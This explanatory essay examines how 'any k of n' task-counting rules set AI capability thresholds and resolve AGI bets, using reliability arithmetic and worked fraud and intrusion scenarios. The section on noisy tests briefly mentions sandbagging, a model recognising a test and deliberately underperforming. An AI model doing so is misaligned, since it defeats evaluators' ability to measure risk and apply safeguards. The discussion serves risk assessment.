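# Counting tasks to set AI capability thresholds: what "any k of n" rules hide about risk

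## How counting rules work

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer or regulator calls for stronger safeguards or further review. Similar thresholds appear in definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do) and in bets about when it will arrive. Whoever writes a threshold has to turn a vague word such as "dangerous" or "general" into something testers can check. A common method is to list several tasks, test the system on each, and count the passes.

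The result depends a good deal on the counting method. Suppose a developer worries that an AI system could defraud companies by posing as one of their suppliers. The developer lists five tasks the fraud involves and tests two systems many times on each. A system passes a task if it succeeds at least 60% of the time.

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who in the company approves payments | 70% | 100% |
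| Write an email in the supplier's style | 70% | 100% |
| Hold a phone call in a cloned voice | 70% | 45% |
| Open a bank account under a false name | 0% | 45% |
| Move the money on before the bank recalls it | 0% | 45% |
| **Tasks passed** | 3 | 2 |
| **Average score** | 42% | 67% |

The same test results can lead to different verdicts depending on the counting rule. Both systems cross the threshold under "any one of the five", only System A does under "three of five", only System B does under "an average of at least 50%", and neither does under "all five".

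A k-of-n threshold is a rule that a system meets by passing at least k of n listed tasks. The rule is disjunctive when k = 1, because any single task is enough, and conjunctive when k = n, because the system must pass every task. The rules in between are longer disjunctions: "three of five" means tasks 1, 2 and 3, or tasks 1, 2 and 4, or any other combination of three. An averaging rule uses scores instead of passes, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. System B's perfect marks for research and email, for example, offset its poor marks on everything else.

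A system's capability profile is the full record of which tasks it passes and fails. Five pass-or-fail tasks allow 2⁵ = 32 profiles. A count reduces each profile to one of six values, zero to five.

### The arithmetic

A minimal passing set is a smallest group of tasks that meets the threshold, so that failing any one of them would miss it. A k-of-n threshold has as many minimal passing sets as there are ways to choose k things from n:

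C(n,k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!)

An "any k of n" rule has C(n,k) minimal passing sets, each made up of exactly k tasks. For three of five, there are 10. Profiles of passes and fails with more than k passes also meet the threshold, so the total number that meet it is C(n,k) + C(n,k+1) + ... + C(n,n). For three of five this is 10 + 5 + 1 = 16, half of the 32 possible profiles. Both counts grow quickly as the list gets longer. "Five of ten" has 252 minimal passing sets, and 638 of the 1,024 possible profiles meet it.

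Two systems that both cross the threshold must have at least 2k − n passed tasks in common, because together they have at least 2k passes spread over only n tasks. If 2k − n is zero or negative, they need not share any. For example, two systems that each pass five of ten tasks may be good at entirely different things.

Any two systems that pass three of five tasks must have at least one passed task in common, since 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, but the shared task can differ from pair to pair. For example, if one system passes tasks 1, 2 and 3, another passes 3, 4 and 5, and a third passes 1, 2 and 4, all three meet the threshold and every pair overlaps, but no task is common to all three. In general, a k-of-n threshold requires no particular ability when k is smaller than n.

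The chance that a system meets the threshold depends on whether the abilities come separately or together. Say that each of the five tasks has a 30% chance of being within the next model's reach. If the tasks are independent of each other, the formula is the one that Auburn University lecture notes on reliability engineering give for machines with spare parts:

P(at least k of n) = the sum, for r from k to n, of C(n,r) × pʳ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ

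For a three-of-five rule with independent tasks and p = 0.3, the probabilities of exactly three, four and five passes are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, which add up to about 16%. If instead a model that can do one task can do them all, the chance of at least three passes is 30%, the same as the chance of at least one pass or of all five.

| Rule | Minimal passing sets | Profiles that pass (of 32) | Tasks any two passing systems must share | Chance of passing, independent tasks | Chance of passing, tasks stand or fall together |
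|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 31 | 0 | 83% | 30% |
| 2 of 5 | 10 | 26 | 0 | 47% | 30% |
| 3 of 5 | 10 | 16 | 1 | 16% | 30% |
| 4 of 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3% | 30% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.2% | 30% |

Real abilities lie somewhere between these two columns. *Reliability of Series and Parallel Systems with Correlated Nodes* (Traylor, 2016) describes a system in which each part receives its own stream of work plus one stream that reaches every part. The larger the common stream, the more closely the parts' loads move together. AI abilities could be similar, each depending partly on something specific, such as training data on banking, and partly on a general competence that improves them all. If an AI passes or fails all five tasks together half of the time, and its results are independent the other half, its chance of passing three of five is 23%.

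When a system passes either all of the tasks or none of them, the choice of k makes no difference, and the profile adds no information to the count. So the more AI abilities rise together, the weaker the objections to k-of-n thresholds are. The objections apply fully to systems with uneven abilities, like A and B above.

### Chains and alternative routes

Whether a passing combination of tasks is also dangerous depends on how the tasks combine to cause harm. A pathway to harm is the sequence of steps by which a capability could lead to a specified harm, and reliability engineering has terms for the structures such pathways can take. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines these terms. A series system fails as soon as any component fails, while a parallel system works until every component has failed. An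 "r out of n" system works as long as any r of its n components work. Series systems (r = n) and parallel systems (r = 1) are special cases of it.

In the Auburn University notes, four components that each work 95% of the time give a series system that works 81% of the time and a parallel system that works 99.999% of the time. When the system is a pathway to harm, "working" means that the harm occurs, so each spare route makes harm more likely.

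The supplier fraud is a chain, or series system, because no money changes hands unless all five steps succeed. System A passes three of the five tasks, so it meets a three-of-five threshold. But it cannot open the bank account, so it cannot steal anything on its own. Opening the account is a bottleneck, a required step that the system cannot yet do. This result is a false alarm, meaning that a system meets the threshold without posing the danger that the threshold stands for. Of the 16 profiles that meet "three of five", 15 are false alarms, because only the profile with all five passes completes this chain.

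System B is the more worrying of the two, although it falls short of three passes. It completes the entire fraud in about 9% of attempts (1 × 1 × 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45), assuming each step succeeds or fails independently. If it tries ten companies, the chance of at least one success is 62%. This is a missed alarm, because the system is dangerous but does not meet the threshold. The miss results more from the pass mark than from the counting, since a 45% success rate counts as a failure when the pass mark is 60%. At a pass mark of 40%, System B would pass all five tasks.

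The average sorts these two systems correctly only by chance. A system that scores 100% on the first three tasks and 0% on the last two averages 60% but completes no frauds.

Calling System A a false alarm assumes that it works alone. A human accomplice could open the account, and then three abilities out of five may be all that the fraudster was missing. Another AI model could also supply the missing abilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, warns that testing models one at a time may understate the risk for this reason. It also describes a bottleneck outside the model. A novice who has learned from an AI system how a chemical or biological weapon works may pose little danger if the materials are impossible to obtain. The report still recommends a cautious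 threshold, because nobody has reliable estimates of how effective such obstacles are. That is a reasonable defence of tolerating some false alarms. It is also an argument for naming the bottleneck, which a bare count does not do, so that somebody can notice when it no longer holds.

For other harms, success at any one task is enough. Suppose the aim is to get a company's confidential file, and the five listed tasks are to guess a password, trick an employee into revealing one, talk the help desk into resetting one, exploit a flaw in unpatched software, and find a copy left on an open server. System C exploits software flaws every time and fails at everything else, so it gets the file. It passes one task of five and averages 20%, so both the three-of-five threshold and the 50% average miss it. If each task is scored pass or fail, 31 of the 32 possible profiles are dangerous. A three-of-five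 threshold catches 16 of them, and the other 15 are missed alarms.

For alternative routes, k = 1 is the right rule, but it can still miss a capable system because of the pass mark. A hypothetical System D with a 30% success rate on each of the five routes passes none of them. If it tries all five, and the attempts are independent, it gets the file 83% of the time.

Most real harms mix chains with alternatives. An attacker may have several ways to complete one step and only one way to complete the next. Traylor notes that engineers can describe any such mixture as parallel groups connected in series or as series groups connected in parallel. One of Traylor's examples, the bridge, has five components. Components 1 and 2 are ways in, 4 and 5 are ways out, and 3 links the two sides. The bridge works if every component in any one of these paths works: 1 and 4; 2 and 5; 1, 3 and 5; or 2, 3 and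 4.

If the bridge is a pathway to harm, a system that passes only tasks 1 and 4 is dangerous, while one that passes only tasks 1, 2 and 3 is harmless. No value of k classifies both correctly. A three-of-five threshold still does rather well, with two false alarms and two missed alarms across the 32 profiles. The same threshold makes 15 errors when the pathway is a pure chain and 15 when it consists purely of alternatives. A count in the middle of the range can therefore be a decent approximation when the pathway mixes chains and alternatives in this way, but someone has to draw the pathway first to know whether it does.

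### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Many capability thresholds appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies developers publish to link the capabilities of their most advanced models to safeguards. The first framework dates from September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds. California law now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds.

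Capability thresholds are often part of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, in which a developer takes a specific action if a model reaches a predefined threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a sound commitment as one that pairs a measurable proxy for the level of risk (the "if") with a measurable standard for the safeguards (the "then"). A model of how the harm would occur should connect the two and show why the safeguards keep the remaining risk at a level the developer has declared acceptable.

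Older industries limit the risk itself, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. Frontier AI frameworks mostly use capability as a proxy for risk instead of setting such numbers.

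Raman and colleagues explain that for rare or unprecedented catastrophes, an estimate of risk either rests on debatable assumptions or gives a range too broad to set a clear threshold. Developers can at least test what a model is able to do, so Raman and colleagues accept capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. Where no single measure is reliable, they recommend using several kinds of evidence together.

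The proxy leaves out everything between the ability and the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that frameworks often do not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world impact, so the level of risk a company accepts has to be inferred from its responses, such as restricting access or delaying a release. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds tend to neglect outside circumstances, including who the attackers are, and that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when they are not tied to a concrete scenario. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, every company received less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

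A task count uses the number of tasks passed as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. To choose k, a developer needs to know whether the steps to harm form a chain or a set of alternatives. Developers often have this information, because they generally base their thresholds on threat models, which METR's survey defines as plausible pathways to catastrophic harm. A threat model that lists its steps shows how they are related, but this information is lost when the threshold is stated only as "at least three".

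### Reasons for counting

One reason to use a counting rule is that it is simple. Even a journalist or board member who could not assess a long argument about attack scenarios can check whether a system passed three tasks.

A count also lets a developer commit to a rule before the results are in. Raman and colleagues ask that thresholds be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. A fixed list with a fixed k comes close to meeting this standard, provided the tasks and pass marks are equally definite. Judgment without fixed tests falls much further short. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. A developer that can decide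 after the test which abilities mattered can explain away almost any result. Disputes over who was right about AGI have the same source, and a count agreed beforehand settles them.

The third and strongest argument is statistical. A test may give the wrong result because the task contains a bug or the evaluator set up the model badly. According to NIST, an r-out-of-n machine keeps working after any n − r components fail, and a k-of-n threshold has the same tolerance for broken tests. Suppose a system can do all five tasks, but each test has a 5% chance of wrongly recording a failure. A rule that requires all five passes then detects the system only 77% of the time. A three-of-five rule detects it 99.9% of the time, the same figure that the Auburn University notes give for a machine that needs three of its five parts to work.

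A three-of-five rule also protects against false alarms. If a system can do none of the tasks but each test has a 5% chance of wrongly recording a pass, a disjunctive (one-of-five) rule raises a false alarm 23% of the time, while a three-of-five rule does so about once in 860 cases. A count in the middle of the range is therefore a sensible choice for a developer with noisy tests and no clear idea of the pathway. However, if a system can do exactly three of the tasks, a single faulty test can still reverse the verdict.

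These figures also assume that the tests fail independently, but a single fault can affect all of them, which engineers call a common-mode failure. For example, evaluators may give the model poor tools on all five tasks. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Researchers call this sandbagging, and Raman and colleagues want evaluators to check for it. If there is a 10% chance of such a shared fault, the detection rate for three of five falls from 99.9% to about 90%, and adding more tasks of the same kind does not restore it.

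A system can meet a three-of-five threshold despite any two failures, whatever their cause. That is correct if the tests were faulty, but if the system really cannot open a bank account, the rule leaves out the one result that decides whether the fraud is possible. Publishing the capability profile next to the count would at least show readers which two failures to look into.

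## Two bets on AGI: two of seven milestones, and eight of ten tasks

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance above 30% that AI systems would reach extremely dangerous levels of ability within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both forecast AI progress, thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* they listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would occur by 1 January 2026 (at even odds) or by 1 January 2030 (at 3:1). The milestones were:

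1. An AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.
2. A lab trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion at cloud providers' prices.
3. An AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, without a calculator.
4. An AI solves more than 80% of the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.
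5. An AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).
6. A robot washes dishes, unloads the dishwasher and stacks the cupboard at close to human speed, without breaking anything.
7. Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two of seven is a very loose threshold. It has 21 minimal passing sets, and 120 of the 128 possible profiles meet it, all except the empty one and the seven with a single milestone. Very different pairs would have settled the bet, such as a dishwashing robot and a safe Tesla, or a good exam result and a very large computing bill. The computing milestone measures spending and computation rather than ability, so a lab could reach it by training a model that turned out to be useless. The bet also counted events across the whole industry, so the two milestones could come from different companies and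 systems.

A two-of-seven bet resolves when the second milestone is reached, so the five hardest milestones don't affect the date. In effect, Barnett and Besiroglu bet on the second-easiest milestone on their own list without checking how easy it was.

### How the first bet ended

The LessWrong user Tomás B. accepted the 2026 version of the bet, with each side staking $500. Nathan Helm-Burger accepted the 2030 version and staked $1,500 against $500 from Barnett and Besiroglu. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet to break even, and Barnett said at the time that they would probably lose.

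AI scores on MATH then jumped. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a difficult dataset, but now downloaded it and found that many of the problems were routine exercises, some simple enough for the calculator website Wolfram Alpha. The earlier record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. Barnett cut the estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. Barnett had chosen MATH as one of the seven milestones, and it was about to be met, but Barnett moved the median forecast for AGI only a few years earlier.

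Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu followed on 23 December. In a retrospective, Barnett found fault with every prediction on the list except the one about dishwashing.

| Milestone | Barnett's view in hindsight | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Guessing alone scores 25%, so 80% is not impressive | Unsettled, because the rule covers every subject |
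| Training run | Growth in computing was on course to reach it | Probably met on cost, far off on operations |
| MATH | About 80% of the problems are routine | Well within AI's ability |
| APPS | Programs can pass the tests and still be wrong | Probably within AI's ability |
| IMO gold | Easier than experts had suggested | Met in 2025 |
| Dishwashing | Still looks right | Unsettled |
| Tesla | Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime | Unsettled |

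The IMO milestone is the clearest. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI progress, reports that AI systems reached gold in 2025 and that several had perfect scores in July 2026. A system at that level should solve MATH problems easily, so the even-odds bet was very likely lost by its deadline. A strict arbiter could still have disputed whether the MATH milestone was met, because the terms exclude any model that saw test questions in training, and the questions had been online since 2021.

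One of the seven items requires a model to score at least 80% on each of MMLU's 57 subjects, which is much harder than averaging 80% across them. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in 2023, but it could still have scored below 80% on several subjects. The exam's answer key also contains mistakes, and a subject with enough of them could keep even a perfect model below 80%. A reader of the retrospective thought Barnett was too dismissive of MMLU, since ordinary people score only about 35% on it.

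The training milestone has the opposite structure, because either half is enough. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Fortune (2026). For that many chips, $1 billion comes to $10,000 each, or about 100 days of rental at $4 an hour. The other half is much harder to meet, so only the $1 billion half matters. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would need about 300 years to reach 10³⁰ operations.

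The two physical milestones depend on evidence that companies may never publish, so either could remain unresolved even if the technology worked. A robot video counts only if its makers report error rates and timings, and the driving milestone requires figures from Tesla that include the mistakes a human driver stepped in to prevent.

Barnett mostly blamed the choice of milestones, which seems fair. But the low threshold made the problem worse, because two weak milestones were enough to lose the bet. If the threshold had been five of seven, the outcome would still be in doubt, since it would depend on MMLU, dishwashing or Tesla.

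Readers' more basic objection was that the list did not match the danger. Barnett had written in the discussion that it would be baffling for AGI to be imminent while robots still could not wash dishes and AI could not do mathematics word problems. One reader answered that an AGI could become dictator of every country without being able to wash dishes. The original poster added that driving and handling objects need very good models of the visual world, while a dangerous system might need only exceptional software engineering. The objectors had the better argument. A takeover through computers would not require washing dishes, and AI could do the mathematics before robots could do the dishes.

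Critics also objected to the odds, because someone who believes a thing is 30% likely has no reason to bet on it at even odds, and money won just before a catastrophe is worth little. Barnett replied to the first point that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should have given the milestones a much higher one. In reply to general criticism, he also said that good concrete bets about AI are very hard to write. The record supports him, but this bet was still useful because it led Barnett to open the dataset, find the mistake and admit it in public. A vague statement about "long timelines" would probably not have led him to do that.

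### From three of five to eight of ten

The second bet grew out of an open letter to Elon Musk. In May 2022 Musk said that AGI would arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic of current AI methods, offered to bet $100,000 against it and named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motivations;
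- read a novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI managed "at least three" of the five tasks, which Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, helped to choose. Marcus wrote in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* that if AI managed only one or two, "we can't very well say we have nailed the general part". The threshold k was therefore meant to measure breadth. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the three-of-five rule in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, after other backers had raised the pool to $500,000. Musk had still not replied by then.

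The original wording allowed three separate products, such as a film summariser, a robot cook and a proof converter, to meet the threshold together without any of them being general. Marcus fixed this in June 2024 with a note saying that a single system had to do all three.

On 30 December 2024 Marcus found someone to bet against: Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* announces the bet and lists the ten tasks they agreed on. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those stakes Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average, and the announcement attributes the odds to his strong confidence.

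A panel of judges accepted by both sides decides the result, with broad discretion, and may take months. The panel judges whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, defined as roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A task can therefore count even if nobody has attempted it, for example because it would be unprofitable. The terms do not allow ten completely separate systems, although some tailoring is fine. The judges may also rule on how general the systems are.

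Four of the five 2022 items reappear on the new list. The fifth, the cooking task, is gone because Marcus and Brundage left out all physical tasks. They did not want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Leaving these tasks out makes the bet a cleaner one about software, but a system could meet the threshold without being able to act in the physical world, so "general" has a narrower meaning here than in the letter to Musk.

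Eight of ten is a far stricter threshold. Only 56 of 1,024 possible profiles, about 5%, meet it, compared with half for three of five. Any two systems that meet it must share at least six abilities, instead of at least one. Marcus and Brundage describe four of their tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert-level and four as at the limits of the most proficient people. A system that meets the threshold can fail at most two tasks, so it must pass at least two from the last group.

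Some critics have therefore complained that the list is too demanding. The research firm Forrester argued in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, published in September 2026, that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. A commenter on the original announcement said the same of the three tasks that require prize-winning books, screenplays and scientific discoveries. Marcus and Brundage's rule only partly addresses this complaint, because a system may fail any two of those three tasks but must still pass the third, which hardly any human could do.

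### The ten tasks in late 2026

On 3 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, to his knowledge, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He was describing what AI had demonstrated, but the judges will rule on what is feasible. The outlook below is therefore an estimate of feasibility, with more than a year to go.

| Task | Outlook | What only the judges can settle |
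|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, summarise it and know when to laugh | Likely | Whether the system gets the jokes |
| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions about it | Likely | How few errors "reliably" permits |
| 3. Write obituaries and short biographies of *New York Times* quality | Unclear | The quality of the writing |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Close | How many games "almost any" covers |
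| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Likely | Persuasiveness |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Length yes, "bug-free" doubtful | How hard to look for bugs |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-level books | Doubtful | Nearly everything |
| 8. Write Oscar-level screenplays | Doubtful | Nearly everything |
| 9. Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries | Discovery yes, independence doubtful | How much human help is "little" |
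| 10. Convert published proofs into checkable form | Likely | Which papers to use |

The estimates for film, novels and legal briefs are based more on the general strength of current models than on direct tests. Each of these tasks has a part that anyone can check, such as whether a cited case exists, and a part that is a matter of taste.

The evidence on games is better. According to Planned Obsolescence, one Claude model finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after several months and about 112,000 steps, and a newer one finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. Neither game was new. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game environments that come without instructions, is closer to what the bet describes. Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the benchmark's maker,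 ARC Prize, reports that Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline. But these environments are much simpler than most commercial games. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, AI agents with purpose-built software won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher.

For code, length is no longer the obstacle. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years and whose results a program can easily check. At 90% reliability, the forecast drops to tasks that take hours or days. The lower figure is the relevant one because Marcus and Brundage's bet uses the words "reliably" and "bug-free", a standard few human programmers could promise to meet over 10,000 lines either.

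Writing may be where AI is weakest. In August 2026, Planned Obsolescence described AI agents' writing as still poor while discussing whether they could write up their own mathematical results. Writing of that quality is far from winning a Pulitzer Prize, but this is one person's judgment, and any verdict on tasks 3, 7 and 8 will be a similar judgment.

The ninth task is the most interesting case. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Zvi (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical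 library confirmed it. Few people would deny that the proof is work of the highest rank. But the bet specifies "little or no human involvement", and Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the models extensively over months. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) likewise notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The judges would also have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, since it has no Nobel Prize.

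The same proof is good but not conclusive evidence for the tenth task, because the bet concerns existing proofs written for human readers. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about this task, a footnote set a concrete test that requires success on all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. This one item in a k-of-n list therefore has its own "all of n" rule, which is hard to meet. A system that converts each paper with 95% probability would get all 20 right only 36% of the time, if its failures are independent.

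The requirement of some generality could also matter. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that an internal model proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when AGI Society wrote. If it holds, generating the solution is evidence for task 9 and formalising and verifying it is evidence for task 10, but two different systems did this work. AGI Society warns against crediting one model with what several have done. Marcus and Brundage's terms are looser. They rule out only "10 completely separate systems", so two or three related models might be acceptable.

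If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, AI would have to pass all eight remaining tasks for Brundage to win, including writing bug-free code and making discoveries with little human help. Even if each task had a 90% chance, the chance of passing all eight would be 43% if they were independent. It would be higher if the abilities rise together, as they probably do to some extent. By early 2025, 54 people had answered *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the forecasting site Metaculus, and together they gave Brundage a 17% chance. Their forecasts predate the 2026 results in mathematics, but the reasons to doubt that AI will pass the writing tasks have changed much less.

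The older three-of-five rule, from the letter Musk didn't answer, looks much easier to meet. An AI could meet it with the film, novel and proof tasks alone, without cooking or writing bug-free code. On a separate Metaculus question, forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would complete at least three of the 2022 tasks before 2030.

### Brilliant systems that fail the test

Suppose a system can write large bug-free programs and make Nobel-level discoveries by itself. These are perhaps the two abilities on the list with the most serious consequences, because such a system could do a good deal of AI research, or of weapons research, without human experts. The other eight tasks can each go either way, so 2⁸ = 256 profiles include both abilities. To reach eight of ten, the system must also pass at least six of the other eight:

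C(8,6) + C(8,7) + C(8,8) = 28 + 8 + 1 = 37

The remaining 219 profiles, or 86%, fail. One of them is a system that can also follow films, read novels, master video games, write legal briefs and formalise proofs. It passes seven of the ten tasks, but Brundage loses the bet because its obituaries, books and screenplays are not good enough. Of the 56 profiles that meet the threshold, 19 lack at least one of the two abilities, and one of those lacks both.

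This is mostly unfair as a criticism of the bet. Marcus and Brundage wanted evidence for the G in AGI, and a system that excels at programming and science but cannot follow a film is not general in their sense, so it should fail. Counting 219 profiles also treats them all as equally likely, but they are not. A system capable of Nobel-level science will almost certainly be able to answer questions about a novel, which means many of the 219 profiles will never exist.

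When Planned Obsolescence scored ten forecasts for 2026, AI was far ahead of expectations in mathematics but roughly on schedule in logistics and video. A count is misleading when AI is this uneven. Its results are spectacular in fields where a computer can check the answer and much weaker where quality is a matter of taste. If the bet ends at seven of ten tasks, the sceptics will be entitled to their $20,000 donation. A newspaper headline about the result could easily give the impression that AI is harmless, but the result wouldn't justify that conclusion.

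The criticism applies more strongly to the first bet, which Barnett and Besiroglu offered in reply to a claim about danger. Its threshold was so low that AI systems could meet it without any dangerous ability.

A fixed count still has an advantage in a bet, because neither side can change the threshold afterwards. In September 2026, Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Marcus could answer with ten tasks already on record, which Brundage had accepted, expecting to win. Forrester had published three criteria in 2025 and now declared them met, though it called one "the thin leg" and said that Astra only just met the other two. Both verdicts involve judgment, but Marcus and Brundage have left theirs to a panel.

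### When every item is required

Metaculus also hosts a long-running question on when the first "weakly general" AI will appear, and its rule is conjunctive. A single system must do all four of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by conversation;
- score at least 90% on a Winograd schema test, which requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
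- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Only one of the 16 possible profiles passes. The last item achieved decides the date, whereas the second decided it in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet and the eighth will decide it in Marcus and Brundage's.

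In late July 2026 the question was still open. The median estimate from about 1,800 forecasters was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of their estimates ran from September 2026 to November 2029. The game requirement appears to be keeping the question open. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted that leading models had already met the other requirements, according to Blockchain News.

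It is odd that a 1984 game still keeps AI from a label as modest as "weakly general" when AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The test conditions may be a bigger obstacle than the game itself. A model that can finish *Pokémon FireRed* in 50 hours has the right sort of ability, but somebody has to run the specified test within the specified number of hours, and there is little commercial reason to do so. Current models could easily reach the required SAT score, but they learn from so much of the internet that a developer might struggle to show that the training data included fewer than ten SAT exams. Forecasters who give a date in 2027 are partly predicting when someone will meet these conditions, and only partly when AI will become more general.

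A positive result under a conjunctive rule is easy to interpret, because it means that one system has all four abilities. Until the question resolves, "not yet" covers 15 possible profiles, from a system that can do nothing on the list to one that falls short only by a few rooms of an old video game.

A claim that AI can do every task on a list is wrong if AI fails even one, so a longer list makes the claim easier to refute. Marcus used this in 2024, when Musk predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would be able to do any intellectual work a human can. Marcus wrote in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that to win a bet against that claim, he would need to show only one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not.

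## AGI defined as a score across ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which also has Marcus among its 33 co-authors, describes AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The test gives partial credit, with up to 10% for each of ten domains, and the total is the "AGI score". This is an averaging rule, and a system counts as AGI at 100%.

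The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from over a century of research into which mental test results correlate. One influential version lists 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and built their ten domains from the rest.

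| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
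| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; answer without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the same shape after it has turned | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

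The definition consists of task descriptions, not a fixed set of questions. Testers use the best tests available and can grade the answers by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good score on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. This approach makes it harder for a developer to get a high score by training on the answers. However, Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may give the same system different scores, which is less likely with a fixed task count.

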